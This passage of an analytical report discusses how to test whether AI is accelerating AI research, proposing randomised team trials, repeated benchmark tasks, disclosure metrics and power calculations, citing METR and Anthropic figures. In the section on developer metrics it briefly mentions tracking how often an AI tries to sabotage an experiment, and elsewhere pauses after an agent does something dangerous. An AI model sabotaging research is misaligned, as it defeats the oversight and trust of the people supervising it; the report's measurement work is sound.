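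Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her own argument about easy ideas running out gives reason to doubt it will compound so smoothly. METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, and sees a significant risk of even faster acceleration. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more data. Even without a bottleneck, each improvement in AI may still add too little research to make the next one come sooner.

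The measured speed-up could come from a feedback loop with a G of only about 0.4, where a G of 1 is the strength needed for self-sustaining acceleration. Such a loop would eventually raise the pace by a factor of 1.7, but it would take time to do so if its strength stayed constant. A fast rise to 1.7 therefore suggests that AI suddenly became more useful or that the loop recently became stronger. Either could have happened with G still below 1.

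METR heard that the speedup in Anthropic's research comes mostly from AI assisting people, not from AI working autonomously, though it saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. McCandlish likewise takes METR to have found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Anthropic's AI was therefore working with a growing staff and a growing supply of chips. METR has good evidence that the company's pace rose and fairly good evidence that AI was part of the cause. Testing whether the pace would keep rising with the same people, chips and data would require separating the gain due to a better model from the gain due to more of those inputs.

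## Designing tests that separate acceleration from continuation

At least four explanations fit a pace that has risen to 1.9 times its old level. Outside inputs may have grown faster, or a new training method may have brought a one-time gain. AI may have made research more productive once and added nothing since. Or each model may be speeding up work on the next by more than its predecessor did. Several of these can be true at once, and they differ mostly in their predictions for later models.

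### What each explanation predicts

The table shows how the pace should change over the next three model generations if only one explanation is true.

| Explanation | If inputs keep growing at recent rates | If inputs stop growing |
|---|---|---|
| Outside inputs grew faster | Rises for a while, then levels off | Drops, then keeps falling |
| New training method | Soon returns to the old pace | Drops below the old pace |
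| One-time gain from AI help | Slowly returns to the old pace | Drops, then keeps falling |
| Cycle feeds itself | Rises with each generation | Drops, then rises with each generation |

While inputs are still growing, a rising pace is weak evidence of feedback from AI, because efficiency takes time to respond to extra research effort. In the earlier example, research effort goes from tripling each year to growing tenfold each year. Six months after that change, efficiency is growing 1.6 times as fast as before. The ratio reaches 1.9 after a year and 2.0 after 18 months, so the pace rises for three generations without any feedback from AI. If AI instead doubles research output once, efficiency grows twice as fast at first, but only 1.4 times as fast after six months and 1.2 times after a year, because the company has used up the easier ideas.

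Freezing the inputs, such as staff and chips, separates the explanations better, though even a self-feeding cycle would slow down at first. Growth in training compute raises capability directly, so freezing compute removes that contribution immediately. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that compute supplied half of recent AI progress. If compute growth supplied 0.5 of an old pace of 1, and still supplies 0.5 of a pace of 1.9, freezing compute cuts the pace to 1.4. Researchers would then check whether the pace climbs from 1.4 or sinks further. No company is likely to freeze its inputs for three generations, so researchers need smaller tests.

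### Giving teams older or newer models

Cunningham and colleagues would like to see a randomised trial of how more capable models affect research. A company could give its newest model to some research teams and an older one to others, with equal staff and compute. The trial would measure how much more research a team does for each additional ECI point, whereas published uplift trials compare AI with no AI.

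The two models must not be too similar, or the test will need too many teams. In the rough calibration, the loop sustains itself if one more point raises research effort by 17%, and the observed increase is about 9%. Suppose results vary a lot between teams, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in natural logarithms. If the models are one point apart, the company would need about 440 teams in each group to separate 17% from 9% by two standard errors. If they are five points apart, it would need only about 20 per group, which a large developer might have.

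The trial would slow the company's research. At 9% per point, a team with the older model does about two thirds as much research as a team with the newer one. If half of the teams keep the older model for three months, the company loses a little over two weeks of research. The company could reduce the loss by giving each new model to teams in random order over several weeks, but few research projects finish that quickly.

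Teams also share code, so improvements that one group makes with the newer model will help the other group and shrink the measured difference. Scoring is difficult too, because reviewers would have to judge the results without knowing which model a team had used, and the company would have to check the best ideas in a larger training run.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose a related design that compares people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI on the same research tasks. They rate it as moderately feasible, because skilled participants are expensive and someone has to set the rules for how people and AI work together. They also warn that differences in people's skills make results from different years hard to compare. Testing two models in the same month, with participants assigned at random, would largely avoid that problem.

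### Giving teams more staff or more compute

To learn whether faster-growing inputs could explain an acceleration, researchers need to know how much each input adds. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Their central estimates of the return to research are above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. But if compute has a weight of about two thirds in research and stays fixed while AI labour grows, those estimates must be divided by three, and all of them fall below 1. Ho and Whitfill inferred that weight from spending shares, and a trial could measure it.

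Cunningham and colleagues propose varying both staff and experimental compute at random, but admit that this is expensive. Doubling one input would also be a weak test of σ, which describes how easily labour replaces compute. With equal weights, doubling a team's staff multiplies research effort by 1.33 if σ is 0.5 and by 1.46 if σ is 2. With ten times the staff, the multipliers are 1.8 and 4.3, a much clearer difference. No company can give a team ten times as many people for three months, but it can give the team ten times as many AI agents, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest AI labour as a cheaper substitute. The result might then hold only for AI labour, not for people.

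The easiest proposed test is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. Suppose a manager answers 1.25, 1.3 and 1.8 times as much progress. The last answer gives λ, the returns to scale, as log₂ 1.8, or about 0.85. The product of the other two is about 1.63, which is less than 1.8, so the manager expects each input to help more when the other grows too. That suggests that σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, is below 1.

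Small errors in the manager's answers can overturn this conclusion. If the manager had answered 1.35 to both of the first two questions, the product would have been 1.82 and σ would have been slightly above 1. METR gave a staff survey little weight in its May review of Anthropic's risk report, partly because of poor calibration. A company could check its managers' calibration by recording their predictions before a team receives more chips and comparing them with what the team then achieves.

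Even good experiments on small models may not settle how strongly compute limits progress. Ho and Whitfill point out that testing whether a method works at frontier scale requires enough compute for a frontier training run. Only a few companies have that much compute, and they have little reason to use it on a question in economics.

### Repeating one task with every generation

A company or an outside group could give each new model the same optimisation task, with the same starting code, tools and budget. METR's test on the NanoGPT contest is nearly ready for this. Each run costs about $10,000, so five runs for each of three model generations would cost about $150,000, far less than any trial with research teams.

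Testers should fix the budget in chip-hours as well as dollars. If the price of running a model halves, a fixed sum buys twice as many attempts, and some of the improvement comes from the extra attempts. Testers should also rerun the older models whenever they change the tools, because otherwise gains from the new tools will look like gains from the new model.

The winning solutions to public tasks are also on the internet, so they may end up in later models' training data. A model that has memorized the last year of contest records will seem much better at research than earlier models, even if it isn't. Private tasks avoid this problem but lack the long history of human attempts.

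Tests like this mostly measure what AI does alone on scored tasks, so they can miss gains from people working with AI. Cunningham and colleagues would prefer a test that gives agents, people and mixed teams a range of budgets to work on real problems from training language models. That would show whether extra spending on agents still stops improving results as early as it did in METR's test. If each generation of agents makes more progress before extra spending stops helping, the feedback is getting stronger.

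### Learning from pauses and shortages

A company that pauses training or runs short of chips creates a natural experiment similar to the right-hand column of the table. If its algorithms improved at an accelerating rate while its compute stayed constant, that would be strong evidence for a self-reinforcing cycle.

Pauses can mislead, though, because research usually continues during them. Suppose a company's models gain 5 points every six months, or 10 a year, and the company then pauses training for two months. The delayed model arrives eight months after its predecessor but contains only six months of research, so the pace appears to fall to 7.5 points a year. The next model arrives six months later with eight months of research, so the pace appears to rise by 78%, to 13.3 points a year, even though research never sped up.

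The reason companies pause may also affect progress. If they stop because an agent has done something dangerous, they will probably restrict their agents at the same time, and slower progress might come from the restrictions rather than the pause.

Chip shortages have the opposite problem. They tend to occur when demand for AI is booming, which is often when models are improving fastest, so progress can be rapid during a shortage even if the shortage is slowing it. Companies also stockpile chips when they expect a shortage, and move the chips they have to their most productive uses. This reduces the shortage's effect for a while, but companies can't keep doing it indefinitely.

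New rules could provide cleaner evidence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes recent proposals to cap the compute for capabilities research and to make developers wait before using a new model for AI research. Such a delay would resemble the trial of older and newer models, but would apply to a whole company at once. If regulators introduced it at different companies on different dates, ideally chosen at random, analysts could compare those companies.

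### How many generations it takes

Suppose the pace of progress at two companies rises from 1 in the first generation of models to 1.9 in the second. In the third, one company stays at 1.9 and the other rises to 2.6. How soon an analyst can tell them apart depends on the error in the models' scores.

In this example, both companies finish a model every six months, and the old pace is 15.5 points a year. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic's scores rose at about this rate before Claude Opus 4.5. Each model then gains 7.75 points on the last one at the old pace, 14.7 at 1.9 times that pace, and about 20 at 2.6 times. The example also assumes that each score has a standard error of 2 points.

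The initial pace of 1 is the same in both cases, so only the last three models matter. If their scores are s₁, s₂ and s₃, the change in the gain between generations is

(s₃ − s₂) − (s₂ − s₁) = s₃ − 2 × s₂ + s₁

The middle score counts twice, so the standard error of this change is 2 × √(1 + 4 + 1), or 4.9 points. If the pace rises to 2.6, the change is 0.7 × 7.75, or 5.4 points. An analyst who requires a change of two standard errors would detect the rise only 19% of the time.

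More generations make it much easier to tell acceleration from continuation. The table's figures hold if the pace keeps rising by 0.7 per generation and the analyst fits a curve to all the scores since the pace first changed.

| Standard error of each score | Paces 1.9, 2.6 | Paces 1.9, 2.6, 3.3 | Paces 1.9, 2.6, 3.3, 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 59% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 2 points | 19% | 76% | over 99% |
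| 4 points | 7% | 26% | 70% |

With an error of 2 points, the analyst needs a fourth generation to have a good chance of detecting the rise and a fifth to be nearly certain of it. The fifth arrives two years after the pace first changed, when the second company is improving its models at four times the old pace. A policy that waits for statistical proof would therefore respond very late.

The bottom row shows the chances of detection if the company finished a model every three months and the pace still rose by 0.7 each time. The analyst would need more generations but less time, with a 70% chance of detection after one year. This is a good reason to score every internal model, including those the company never releases.

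These chances assume independent errors. A new benchmark that happens to suit the latest models would raise several scores together, and a longer series would not remove that error.

The result also depends on where the analyst places the first break. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports two of Anthropic's estimates for Claude Mythos Preview. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break one model later, at Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28.

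### What developers would have to publish

Most of these tests have to take place inside AI companies, but outsiders could do a lot with better figures. Cunningham and colleagues name three main gaps: how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the companies, how research spending divides between people, data, experiments and research agents, and how much AI contributes, for example the share of technical advances it produces. To fill them, developers would have to publish:

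- the training compute of each model since 2024
- gains in algorithmic efficiency at several sizes of training run
- research staff over time, with researchers, engineers and levels of seniority counted separately
- yearly spending on experiments and on research agents, by area of research
- total research spending, with a price index that covers both wages and chips
- spending on data

The date on which each model finished training would make the list much more useful.

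Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics. The most useful for detecting acceleration are the number of researchers, the division of compute between activities, the share of research spending that goes to compute, and the yearly fall in the compute needed for a given test result. They consider the first three fairly easy for companies to track. Some of the others, such as how often an AI tries to sabotage an experiment, track whether people can still supervise AI research. These matter for safety but are little help in detecting acceleration. Chan and colleagues also suggest using software to record how researchers spend their time. Its records would replace guesses such as Kwa's 50% for coding, though employees may object to the monitoring.

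None of these figures is informative alone. Chan and colleagues treat a rise in compute's share of spending as a possible sign of automation, but that share would also rise if a company bought more chips for experiments. An analyst would also need to know how the company divides its compute, to see whether the extra chips were running research agents.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the more sensitive figures in confidence, including how companies divide their compute and what share of their spending goes to it, and perhaps publish industry totals. Those totals would be better than nothing, but they could hide an acceleration at a single company. Each company's growth rates and spending shares would be enough for growth accounting.

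*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* lists figures that Anthropic has released on its contributors' productivity, AI's role in development, the company's ability to oversee and interrupt research agents, and the resources those agents use. The paper also objects that metrics like those of Chan and colleagues lag behind events and that nobody has said what value would indicate too much risk. Acceleration does have a natural threshold, since the core loop sustains itself when G exceeds 1. But that threshold can't serve as a safety limit, because a company could be dangerous well below it.

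### What forecasters expected in 2025

Forecasts made before the recent acceleration are a baseline for judging how surprising it is. In a pilot study published in August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of forecasting on general questions, whether AI progress would become three times as fast (METR, 2025).

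The exact question was whether, before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 through 2023. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought physical compute was unlikely to grow much faster and expected any acceleration to come mostly from improvements made after pretraining.

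METR also asked how certain test results would change these forecasts. Assuming that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. Outperforming people on day-long research tasks would have changed the forecasts little, since many participants already expected AI to do so by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert forecasters thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

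METR calls the results only suggestive. The sample was small, at eighteen people, the experts were not typical of the field, and answers to several questions differed by several orders of magnitude. The question also concerns total progress, so a threefold acceleration would count whether it came from AI, a new training method or more chips.

It is unclear how Anthropic's recent pace compares with the threshold. At 1.9 times its old rate, the company gains about 29 points a year, roughly 3.5 times the 8.3 points a year that Epoch AI measured for the best models before April 2024. If Anthropic kept up that pace for two years, it would seem to pass the threshold. But by the usual estimates for the earlier period, training compute grew 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grew 13.5-fold a year. At 6.5 points per natural-log unit of effective compute, 29 points a year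 corresponds to about 90-fold growth, which is only 1.7 times the earlier rate on a log scale. METR's question leaves the comparison of models to a hypothetical panel, so the answer would depend heavily on that panel's judgement.

Later forecasts mostly concern other events, so they don't show how the 20% and 8% would have changed. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI would build its successor alone by the end of 2028. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's report led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. Asking the same participants the 2025 question again would be a cheap way to measure how the 20% and 8% forecasts have changed, if METR first settled how to compare the models.

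### A checklist of misleading signs

Signs that can falsely suggest acceleration:

- Industry totals grow faster because a fast-growing company has become a larger part of them. Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026, although OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold.
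- The reference period was unusually slow.
- The analyst chose the date of the break after seeing the scores.
- Scores rise mainly on tasks that a program can grade.
- A company releases a backlog of research after a pause.
- Self-reported uplift rises, but the wording of the question or the group of respondents has changed.

Signs that can falsely hide it:

- The best models are close to the top of the tests.
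- The data leave out unreleased models.
- Companies spend longer testing each model before release.
- Growth in compute or staff slows while the feedback from AI gets stronger, so the overall pace stays level.
- An industry average includes one company that is accelerating and several that are not.
- A company reports that its speed-up is below a threshold without saying how close it is.
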